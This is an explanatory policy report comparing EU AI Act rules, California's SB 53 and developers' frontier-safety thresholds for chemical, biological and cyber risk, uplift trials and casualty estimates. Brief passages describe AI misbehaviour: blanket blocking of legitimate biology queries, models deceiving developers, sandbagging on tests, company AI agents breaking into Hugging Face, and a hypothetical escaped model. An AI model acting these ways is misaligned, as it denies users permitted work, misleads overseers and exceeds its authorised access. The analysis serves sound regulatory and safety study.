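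The company must then estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It could give a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, or describe the attack as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". Either format satisfies the Code, but "high" could mean 40 casualties or 40,000, so a company that used words might still have to do more work to determine whether the risk meets California's definition. The Code also requires state-of-the-art estimation methods, so the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could object to a one-word estimate if better methods were available.

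Next, the company sets its systemic risk tiers. For the four specified risks, it must define the tiers by what the model can do. It may add a casualty estimate to a tier but can't use one in place of a capability. Our company might set a lower tier at which the model helps people with basic training complete stages where they would normally fail, and a higher tier at which it helps experts make a known pathogen more dangerous. For other risks, a company can use different acceptance criteria if tiers don't suit the risk.

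At least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so when a model reaches the top tier, the company has to add a new one above it. The company must also describe the protections each tier would require and estimate when its models will reach the next tier.

Suppose novices in the company's trial do better with the model but still fail at one stage. The model appears to be just below the lower tier. The Code requires a safety margin that allows for abilities the tests may have missed, possible later improvements to the model, and the possibility that users will get around its safeguards. A careful company would probably treat the lower tier as reached. It might then filter dangerous answers, limit some functions to vetted users and repeat the assessment. It can go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has to restrict the model or keep it off the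 market.

The Code requires the company to justify its capability tiers by explaining why the risk of severe harm is acceptable when a model stays below a given tier, or has reached it but has the right protections. The Code does not prescribe a method for this argument or set an acceptable number of expected deaths. The company sends the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time the model is released, containing its reasoning and the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

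Two companies could therefore run different tests, set different tiers and both follow the Code. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds biological evaluations hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It recommends that companies report uplift in a standard format and match each capability threshold to a named response. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is enforcing the rules against definitions it has little power over. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would show outsiders where companies' choices differ without dictating those choices. The taxonomy wouldn't settle which companies' tiers were strict enough.

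The Office may eventually have its own test results to compare with the companies' results. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological threat evaluations for the Office as part of a consortium that will monitor CBRN risks.

The Code's rules on protecting model weights describe in numbers the kind of actor who might steal a model. Companies must guard against outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The Code gives no similar profile of people who might use a model to cause harm.

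### Serious incidents and California's threshold

The Act requires companies to report events of a much smaller size than the disasters in these scenarios. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
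- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

*Article 55* requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". A single death is enough to require a report, even if it doesn't result from a systemic risk. The Code sets deadlines that start when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and they apply even if the provider only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model led to the harm. The provider has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for the remaining harms, which include serious harm to mental health. It must update its report at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, and submit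 a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

California's usual deadline is 15 days, but the larger difference is in which events count.

| Event | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| A model's advice indirectly leads to one death | Report only if another condition applies, such as stolen weights or loss of control | Report within 10 days |
| A chatbot's advice contributes to a chemical attack with 40 casualties, some of them fatal | Unclear | Report within 10 days |
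| A gang uses a model to disrupt a power grid irreversibly | Probably no report | Report within 2 days |
| A thief copies a model's weights but nobody is hurt | No report | Report within 5 days, though a company could dispute this |
| A model deceives its developer outside a test and demonstrably increases catastrophic risk, but causes no harm | Report within 15 days | Probably no incident report |

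Whether the theft of model weights counts as a serious incident is open to dispute. The Code sets a reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them, and the Act prevails where the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a theft that led to no further harm doesn't count, and the AI Office could reply that the theft itself was serious harm to property.

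California's threshold for reporting deception is lower. Under the Code, deception that could have caused a serious incident but didn't is a "near miss". The Office might still learn of it through an update to the company's Model Report, but a near miss requires an update only if it materially undermines the case that the model's risks are acceptable. The company then has "a reasonable amount of time" to make the update.

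The Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*), but it has given little detailed guidance on when an incident is serious enough to report. The Commission's longer draft guidelines, in *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), concern a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those the Act regulates because of their intended use.

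### Who signed, and what the Commission has clarified

Most of the leading American developers have signed the Code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter is optional for signatories that don't build a model with systemic risk, and some of the smaller ones may never build one.

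Meta was not among the Code's first 26 signatories and had already announced that it wouldn't sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot were also missing from the list. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements if it puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market. The European Commission expects such companies to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

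The Commission's 2026 guidance has mostly addressed questions other than how grave a risk must be. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes the AI Office's answers on topics such as the computing threshold, modified models and incident reporting. In October, the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company must manage systemic risk. The Office can still issue guidance on the Code's other concepts, and it plans to review the Code at least every two years. It could use either to suggest what counts as a "significant" impact, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

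## Developers' thresholds: whom a model helps, and how much

The Code of Practice requires companies to set capability tiers but doesn't specify which attackers to consider or how much help is too much. The largest developers had already answered those questions in their voluntary safety frameworks. Most of their thresholds concern amateurs, experts and biological weapons, but small differences in wording can put the same model above one company's threshold and below another's.

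OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability specifies an actor, a task, an amount of help and the tools to compare it against. As METR quotes it, a model reaches the threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic, relevant technical background as a novice, and measures the help against what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Another part of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the scale of harm, defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

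### Seven companies' thresholds for weapons

The table breaks down the companies' wording on chemical, biological and other CBRN weapons in the same way. Anthropic's wording is from the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's is from April 2025, and the company was still applying that framework in September 2026. The other companies' wording is from 2025. "Hybrid" marks a threshold that combines an actor with a scale of harm, which may be stated in the threshold or elsewhere in the framework.

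| Threshold | Actor | Compared with | Amount of help | Task | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | No date or tools given | "Significantly help" | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon, and deploy it | "Catastrophic damages", no figure |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Design and deploy a new agent from start to finish | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse (hybrid) |
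| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars (hybrid) |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | No date or tools given | "Enable" | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or have the model engineer a threat by itself | Same as for High (hybrid) |
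| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Uplift" | Carry out one of the company's reference scenarios | Extra expected harm at "severe scale", no figure (hybrid) |
| Meta, known medium-impact weapons | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Unclear, but the model must "uniquely enable" the attack | Enough to succeed at complex laboratory work | Make a known chemical or biological weapon | "Medium-impact", no figure |
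| Microsoft, High | A STEM-educated person (known weapon) or a PhD-level expert (new one) | No date or tools given | "Meaningful uplift" | Develop and deliver a CBRN weapon | None |
| Amazon, description of CBRN risk | Malicious actors | None | "Guide" | Develop CBRN weapons | "Severe public safety risks" |
| xAI, malicious use | Malicious users | None | Judged largely by benchmark scores | Use CBRN or cyber weapons | Figures close to the state laws' (hybrid) |

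The companies disagree on who counts as an amateur. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), which would include a physicist who has never grown a cell culture. OpenAI's novice must have a *relevant* background, so the physicist may not qualify. Microsoft calls a person with a STEM education "medium-skilled" and mentions low-skilled people only at its top level, Critical. A model that could guide a biology graduate, but not a physicist, through making a known pathogen would meet OpenAI's wording. It would probably meet Anthropic's too, although Anthropic could argue that the model has to help STEM graduates in general.

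Help to experts is harder to classify. The model in the earlier example, which helped only trained microbiologists with a known pathogen, falls below both of OpenAI's thresholds as well as Anthropic's, because the microbiologists aren't novices and the pathogen isn't new. Microsoft would probably rate it Medium, the second-lowest of four levels, which covers some help to an expert with a known threat. Meta has a scenario in which a well-resourced, highly skilled group scales up production of a high-impact biological agent, so whether the model fits would depend on the group's funding and the pathogen. Google DeepMind defines its actors by resources, not skill, so its threshold could cover the microbiologists if they had a modest budget and the model added enough expected harm.

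None of the companies puts a number on the help in these thresholds, and "significant" and "meaningful" could refer to either a relative or an absolute increase in the chance of success. For example, if a model raised a novice's chance from one in a thousand to one in five hundred, it would double the risk, but the novice would still almost certainly fail.

Developers' thresholds are worded similarly but differ in the task a model must help with. OpenAI's High threshold covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also covers deploying it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) contains two versions of the company's threshold for amateurs at the time. The main text requires the model to help people "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while a footnote requires help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. A model that was very helpful for dispersal but useless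 for production would meet the footnote's version but might not meet the main text's. Anthropic's current policy uses "and".

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons always compares its models with the AI of 2023, so the uplift from successive models adds up. But when Anthropic decides whether to go ahead, it can also use a "marginal risk analysis", which argues that its own models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the risk report containing it must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic could therefore release a model that was far above the threshold because a competitor's model was just as dangerous.

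### Death counts inside company policies

OpenAI's figures for severe harm are on the same scale as those in Anthropic's 2023 policy, far above California's threshold. xAI's 2025 framework used figures close to those in the state laws.

Companies' frameworks also use harm figures differently than laws do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind start with severe harm, identify the capabilities that would make it more likely, and test models against the resulting thresholds. They had to consider a death toll when writing the thresholds, but they don't have to estimate one for each new model.

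Google DeepMind's threshold is more of a hybrid because the harm is part of the test. To apply it literally, the company has to compare the harm it would expect with the model to the harm it would expect without generative AI, and decide whether the difference is severe. This is close to what SB 53 requires of developers, except that Google DeepMind's framework gives no figure at which harm becomes severe.

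Anthropic's COVID-19 comparison is in a footnote to its threshold for novel weapons, and its threshold for known weapons has no such footnote. The pandemic killed millions of people, so a new nerve agent that could kill ten thousand would fall short of the footnote's scale, even though that is about 200 times California's threshold.

Anthropic's earlier thresholds covered all CBRN weapons, but its current ones cover only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological threats as areas the company is still researching, without full thresholds. SB 53 and the EU Code cover all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI also handles persuasion outside its framework, whereas Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code include harmful manipulation.

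### Anthropic's change to the threshold for novel weapons

A developer can change the result of an assessment by changing how much help the threshold requires. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. A later, broader threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors with novel weapons. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with the current one, which covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

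Anthropic's new, more specific wording describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if it lets this team design a new agent, check that it works, formulate it and spread it without the help of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that only made the specialist twice as fast, or helped the team do most of this work, would not meet the threshold.

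Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the revision among its policy changes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company acknowledges in the report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but concludes that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, acknowledging this would have come very close to admitting that the models had crossed the threshold.

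Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". This reason has some merit. If the main obstacle to a new pandemic weapon is the shortage of people who can design one, a threshold about replacing those people addresses the right risk, whereas "significantly help" could cover an efficient literature search. But the timing is awkward, because the company released Claude Mythos 5 the following month. In that model's system card, the report on testing that accompanies a release, Anthropic (2026) described its finding that the model was below the threshold as a much less clear judgment.

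The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a reasonable main scenario is one in which scarce expertise stops being a barrier, but he worries about a threshold that covers only that scenario. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, a leading company will change the threshold or find some other way around it. If a model stays technically below the threshold but is obviously dangerous, he expects the company to act as though the model had crossed it. Mowshowitz thinks the bar for loosening a rule should be much higher, particularly when a release is pending, because these policies were originally meant to set the response in advance.

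The second half of the prediction fits what Anthropic did. It restricted access to advanced biology research capabilities in Mythos 5 and then in its successor, Mythos 5.1, though it had placed both models below the threshold. The change of wording therefore mattered less for those safeguards than it does for security. For models above the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect model weights roughly to the fourth level on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level meant to stop well-resourced attackers. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that recommendation on its own.

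### Uplift trials, expert probing and automated tests

A controlled uplift trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps someone. The developer recruits people who match the actor described in the threshold and gives them a task that stands in for part of a weapons project. Some get the model, and the rest get only the comparison tools. Graders who don't know which group a participant was in score the results, and the uplift is the difference between the groups' scores.

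Almost every step of an uplift trial involves a compromise. Having volunteers make a weapon would be reckless, so they write plans or work with harmless substitutes. A developer that compares its model with the tools of 2021 has to keep the control group away from chatbots, and probably from AI summaries in search engines. The model's safeguards are also a problem, because when the model refuses to answer, the trial doesn't measure its abilities. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that refusals lowered scores in its uplift trials, its expert probing and its automated tests on known weapons. For several results, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual safety training, and even that version occasionally refused.

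In a recent trial, Anthropic had biologists with PhDs work on plans for a biological weapon with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the model's system card, no plan both benefited greatly from the model and could credibly have worked. The trial provides evidence about the threshold for experts but little evidence about whether a science graduate could make a known pathogen, partly because PhD biologists need less help and planning isn't the same as laboratory work.

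For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran a related exercise on a defensive problem. It paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in using language models and gave them 16 hours to find new ways of developing resistance to engineered pathogens. Independent experts graded the results. Anthropic wanted to see whether generalists with AI could match world-leading specialists, which is almost exactly the question in the threshold for novel weapons. Because the task was beneficial, participants could work on it in earnest. But with only five biologists, one unusually strong or weak participant could change the result, and protecting against a pathogen is somewhat different from designing one.

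Expert probing, or red teaming, is less formal. Specialists and non-specialists question the model about each stage of a weapons project and score how much it helps and how feasible the resulting plan is. The experts can follow up on suspicious answers and notice mistakes that an automated test would miss. But their judgments are subjective, and few people are qualified to make them.

Automated tests are cheaper, and developers can repeat them on every version of a model. Anthropic's tests for known weapons cover long virology tasks, questions about laboratory images, and whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past DNA suppliers' screening. For novel weapons, the company worked with the biotechnology firm Dyno Therapeutics on a task that involved modeling and designing RNA sequences, and compared the model with 57 skilled human participants. A high score on such a test shows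 that a model has one of the skills the dangerous capability requires, but the developer still has to judge how much that skill would help a real team.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. The model was modestly better than its predecessors, but its original ideas were weak, its strategic judgment was poor, its technical confidence was poorly calibrated, and it made errors that took considerable expertise to catch. A team without an expert might never notice those errors, which is a good reason to doubt that the model could replace one.

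*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees with the conclusion but objects that it relies too heavily on a small number of people. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimate that the human participants in the RNA task had two to ten times the resources the model had, so the test may have understated the model's ability. Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological findings, although it had given outsiders access to test other risks.

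### Decisions without proof

Anthropic has never had to prove that a model crossed its threshold for helping amateurs before adding protections. It set this precedent in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had been well below the threshold but was improving on related tasks. Anthropic decided then that its next frontier model would have stronger protections whether or not tests showed they were needed.

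Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tests, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from anything they had tried. These results didn't establish that the model had reached the threshold, but Anthropic could no longer rule it out. The company activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, including classifiers that screen conversations for help with biological weapons and tighter controls against theft of the weights. It left open the possibility of removing them if further evaluation showed they were unnecessary. It did rule out the need for the next, stricter level of protections.

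The question was still open more than a year later. In its September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes the threshold for amateurs. Anthropic treats the model as if it does, because it is generally more capable than models that already had the protections. The company also says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are in place. This is a sensible use of scarce biologists, but it means the public may never learn how much these models help a novice.

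In practice, this lowers the threshold. As written, a model crosses it if it *can* significantly help people with basic training, but in practice the company treats a model as crossing it unless it can show otherwise. This becomes harder to show as models improve, because a weak model clearly fails, while a strong one produces ambiguous results that take longer to interpret. A wrong guess in the cautious direction can also block ordinary research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how hard it is to separate such research from dangerous work, and the company initially blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use.

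OpenAI made a similar decision about computer hacking on August 7, 2026, when it determined that Astra, a model still in development, *may* have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI then extended automated monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work involving the model. Many training and evaluation jobs stayed on hold until they could meet those rules. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. It took some of its wider measures partly because its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

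By September 1, OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model the company had placed at that level. The precaution turned out to be right, and the extra monitoring had been running for more than three weeks by the time the company was sure. The early start matters particularly at the Critical level, where OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

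Treating a threshold as crossed is only useful if the resulting protections work. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its biological-weapons filters had been off for conversations on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. They were off from May 2025, when it first released a model with the filters, until April 2026. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside vendors that hired them had no screening that could stop even people with basic technical training, so the group may have included the actors the threshold describes. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and its staff read the 62 high-risk ones that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

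### Thresholds with no human actor

Uplift trials can't show whether a model would cause harm on its own. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds that don't involve a human attacker, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. Google DeepMind separates its thresholds for misuse from those for machine-learning research and misalignment, and xAI has a separate category for loss of control. OpenAI is still researching several such risks, including long-range autonomy, models that copy themselves and spread, and "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests.

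Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how much people rely on the model and what they give it access to. The same model could therefore cross the threshold inside an AI company, where it helps train its successors and collects evidence about their safety, but not in a school. Anthropic considers the threshold applicable to Mythos 5.1 but argues that the risk is low, citing evidence about the model's behavior and the use of monitoring.

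The threshold for automated research is the most quantitative in Anthropic's policy, though it contains no casualty figure. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, a normal year of progress combines three times as much computing power with algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Progress has doubled if one year brings the gain of two such years, which is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

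This precision hasn't made the threshold easy to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the version of the threshold then in force, but said that this was becoming harder to establish and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its more capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its broader conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. This finding doesn't prove that the risk was high.

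Anthropic clarified the threshold in April and revised it again in July. The July revision excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress dry up, leaving the overall pace the same, because Anthropic's concern is the start of runaway acceleration. A company's models could therefore do most of its research without crossing the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had already made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased model in that report scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold in September. Mowshowitz (2026) used the title "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for the section on this threshold in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next model's system card.

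OpenAI's description of Astra's hacking abilities doesn't specify an attacker's skill level. Given the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A novice, a government agency or, in principle, the model itself could start such an attack. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold specifically for cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd even if they are less likely than a pandemic to be catastrophic by themselves. So if the two companies built equally capable hacking models, only OpenAI's would cross a cyberattack threshold in its developer's voluntary policy.

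## Getting from an actor threshold to a number of deaths

An actor threshold describes one kind of attacker and how much a model would help them. To estimate how many people that help might harm, a developer also has to know how often such attackers try and how bad their successful attacks are. For a law like California's SB 53, the calculation is:

> added events per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × share of successes above the harm floor

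The harm floor is the level that harm must exceed to count, such as 50 casualties in California. An event is an attack whose harm exceeds the floor.

The proposal to judge AI models this way goes back to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which suggested that companies borrow risk thresholds from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given size may become. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. The paper recommends using these limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating the resulting risk.

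### The three terms

The number of attempts is usually the hardest term to estimate. It covers every serious attempt by that kind of attacker, wherever they can get the model. A company sees some of the misuse on its own service, but intelligence agencies and the police know more about who wants to carry out an attack and what resources they have. Koessler and colleagues give this division of knowledge as one reason the risk is hard to estimate.

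The number of attempts also depends on how the company releases the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the expected harm by a factor for access. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's servers and lower for one with restricted access. It can be higher for a model whose weights anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards.

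The rise in the chance of success is the chance with the model minus the chance without it, in percentage points. Uplift trials provide evidence about this difference, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use inconsistent baselines.

The rise is hard to measure directly in a trial because a novice's chance of completing a whole attack is small. A trial would need roughly a thousand people in each group to tell a success rate of 1% from one of 0.1%. Modelers therefore split the attack into stages and multiply the chances of completing each one. If a novice has an 18% chance at each of four stages, the chance of completing all four is about 0.1%. If an AI model raises each chance to 32%, the overall chance rises to about 1%. A trial of a single stage would need only around 150 people in each group to detect that change.

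Actual trials can be much smaller. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or a competing model, Kimi K3. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material uplift, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. Such a sample is weak evidence for a firm conclusion. Comparing two models also can't show how much either helps beyond what a search engine provides.

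The share of successes above the floor depends on the weapon, the place and the emergency response, so epidemiologists and weapons specialists can estimate it better than AI developers can. It also depends on what counts as success. If success means making the agent, many successes will harm nobody, because the attacker still has to release it. If success means releasing the agent, fewer attempts will succeed, but a larger share of the successes will be above the floor. Estimates of the success rate and of this share have to use the same definition.

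### An invented example

Suppose a new model could help two kinds of attacker, novices and a few well-resourced groups. All the figures here are invented.

| | Novices | Well-resourced groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.1 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 60% |
| Added successful attacks per year | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Share that harm more than 50 people | 40% | 90% |
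| Added events above 50 casualties per year | 0.036 (one in 28 years) | 0.009 (one in 111 years) |

For novices, the calculation is 10 × 0.009 × 0.4 = 0.036 added events a year. If only 5% of their successful attacks harm more than 1,000 people, the model adds 0.0045 events of that size a year, or one in 222 years. With the same model and attackers, the higher floor makes the result eight times smaller.

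The model makes novices ten times as likely to succeed and the groups only a fifth more likely, but it adds ten percentage points to a group's chance of success and less than one to a novice's. Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring absolute increases for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The groups account for a fifth of the added events above 50 casualties, which a threshold that mentions only novices would miss. If the floor were raised to 1,000 casualties and half of the groups' successful attacks exceeded it, the groups would add 0.005 such events a year, slightly more than the novices.

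One more multiplication gives the expected number of deaths. If the novices' successful attacks killed 200 people on average, the model would add 0.09 × 200 = 18 expected deaths a year. This figure is useful for comparing the model with other dangers, but it is a poor guide to whether the model meets California's definition, because 18 separate incidents a year with one death each would give the same average and none would come near 50 casualties.

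The formula also assumes that the model doesn't change the number of attempts or the severity of successful attacks. If it does, the developer has to calculate the yearly rate of events with the model and subtract the rate without it.

### When one definition applies and the other doesn't

A model can satisfy both definitions, either one, or neither.

| | Actor threshold crossed | Actor threshold not crossed |
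|---|---|---|
| **Harm definition met** | The model teaches science graduates to make and spread a deadly pathogen | The model helps people who are already skilled, contributes to an accident, or causes mass harm by itself |
| **Harm definition not met** | The model helps novices carry out attacks too small to count | The model gives little help to anyone and can't do serious harm alone |

A threshold for novices covers none of the following three cases. The trained microbiologists from the earlier example belong in the top right, at least if "expert-level assistance" refers to the quality of the help. An accident like the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union would also belong there if the state weapons program had used a model's expert advice. Nobody would have intended the release, but the model would have helped create the weapon. The escaped model that shuts down a hospital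 network could belong there too, since it gives nobody any uplift.

A real case from 2025, described in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), is an example for the bottom left. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations in a month, then demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. The agent arguably gave the kind of "meaningful uplift" to a low-skilled actor that Microsoft's framework mentions. But even 17 ransoms at the maximum would total $8.5 million, less than a hundredth of California's $1 billion threshold.

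The estimate of deaths should also include small biological attacks if the threshold covers them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a review that found nine deaths from terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. A model that helped novices repeat attacks like these might cross a threshold that mentions biological weapons without specifying a level of harm, but it would probably stay below Anthropic's, which requires serious potential for catastrophic damage.

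A harm can also fall outside the legal definition because of how it happens. The $2 billion cyberattack under human direction does enough damage to meet SB 53's threshold, but it doesn't fit any of the law's three pathways. The formula can therefore be used with SB 53 only for attacks that fit one of those pathways.

### A company floor in the thousands and a legal floor of 50

OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and California's starts at 51. In the invented example, the model's help to novices adds 0.036 events a year above 50 casualties but only 0.0045 above 1,000, so seven-eighths of the added events cause 51 to 1,000 casualties. A company that set its capability threshold to keep disasters above 1,000 casualties rare would leave most of the incidents covered by California's definition out of its calculation.

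The size of this gap depends on the weapon. A chemical attack could easily harm a few hundred people and no more. A contagious virus is more likely either to die out early or to spread to thousands, so the choice of floor probably matters less for a virus.

The gap also doesn't always lead to weaker protection. A filter that blocks help with making nerve agents works against small attacks as well as large ones. The gap matters when a model falls just short of the company's threshold and so has no such filter, or when the company argues that the remaining risk is acceptable because very few attacks would kill thousands. That argument could be right about the company's own floor, and the remaining risk could still be catastrophic under SB 53.

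### Estimates for biological attacks

Righetti's report is the fullest published attempt to convert a biological capability into a number of deaths. It covers lone attackers and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus, but not anthrax, larger groups or state programs.

The model has six inputs. Two give the number of attempts per year: the number of people with the right education and money, and the share of them who would try in a given year. Two more give the chance that an attempt succeeds: the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and the share of those who would overcome practical obstacles such as screening of DNA orders. The last two are the chance that a released virus reaches the floor of 10,000 deaths and the average death toll if it does.

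Righetti then asks what would happen if AI reached two capability thresholds. The first is that, in a controlled trial, AI enables another 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make an influenza virus within three months. The second is that AI helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges finds satisfactory. This actor threshold includes a number, whereas companies use the words "significantly" or "meaningful" in theirs.

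The table multiplies Righetti's best guesses for each group. The first figure in each pair is without the new AI capabilities and the second is with them.

| Group | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 biologists with laboratory PhDs | 0.045, unchanged | 13%, then 27% | 0.12%, then 0.24% |
| 20 million people with STEM degrees | 0.6, then 1.2 | 0.26%, then 2.9% | 0.03%, then 0.69% |
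| 200 million others | 2, then 4 | 0.03%, then 0.26% | 0.01%, then 0.21% |

The totals are close to those from Righetti's own simulation, in which the chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1% a year and expected deaths, before any safeguards, rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Almost all years would have no such epidemic, and the average comes from a small chance of a disaster that kills millions.

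Biologists account for most of the risk without the new capabilities, although they are by far the smallest group. With the new capabilities, most of the risk comes from people with STEM degrees, which supports the companies' focus on amateurs. But the risk from biologists also doubles, and a threshold restricted to people with basic training would exclude that increase.

The table also shows how much the increase in risk depends on the number of attempts. Righetti assumes that more people would try once they knew that AI could help them, so attempts by STEM graduates double from 0.6 a year. Without that doubling, the increase in risk from this group would have been about 0.3 percentage points instead of almost 0.7. An uplift trial would give the same result in both cases, because it measures only how often participants succeed.

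Righetti's estimates are very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with the new capabilities runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the range for expected deaths from 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, at 0.6% and 8,000 deaths a year. Because they had read Righetti's reasoning and figures first, their broad agreement is weaker confirmation than independent estimates would have been.

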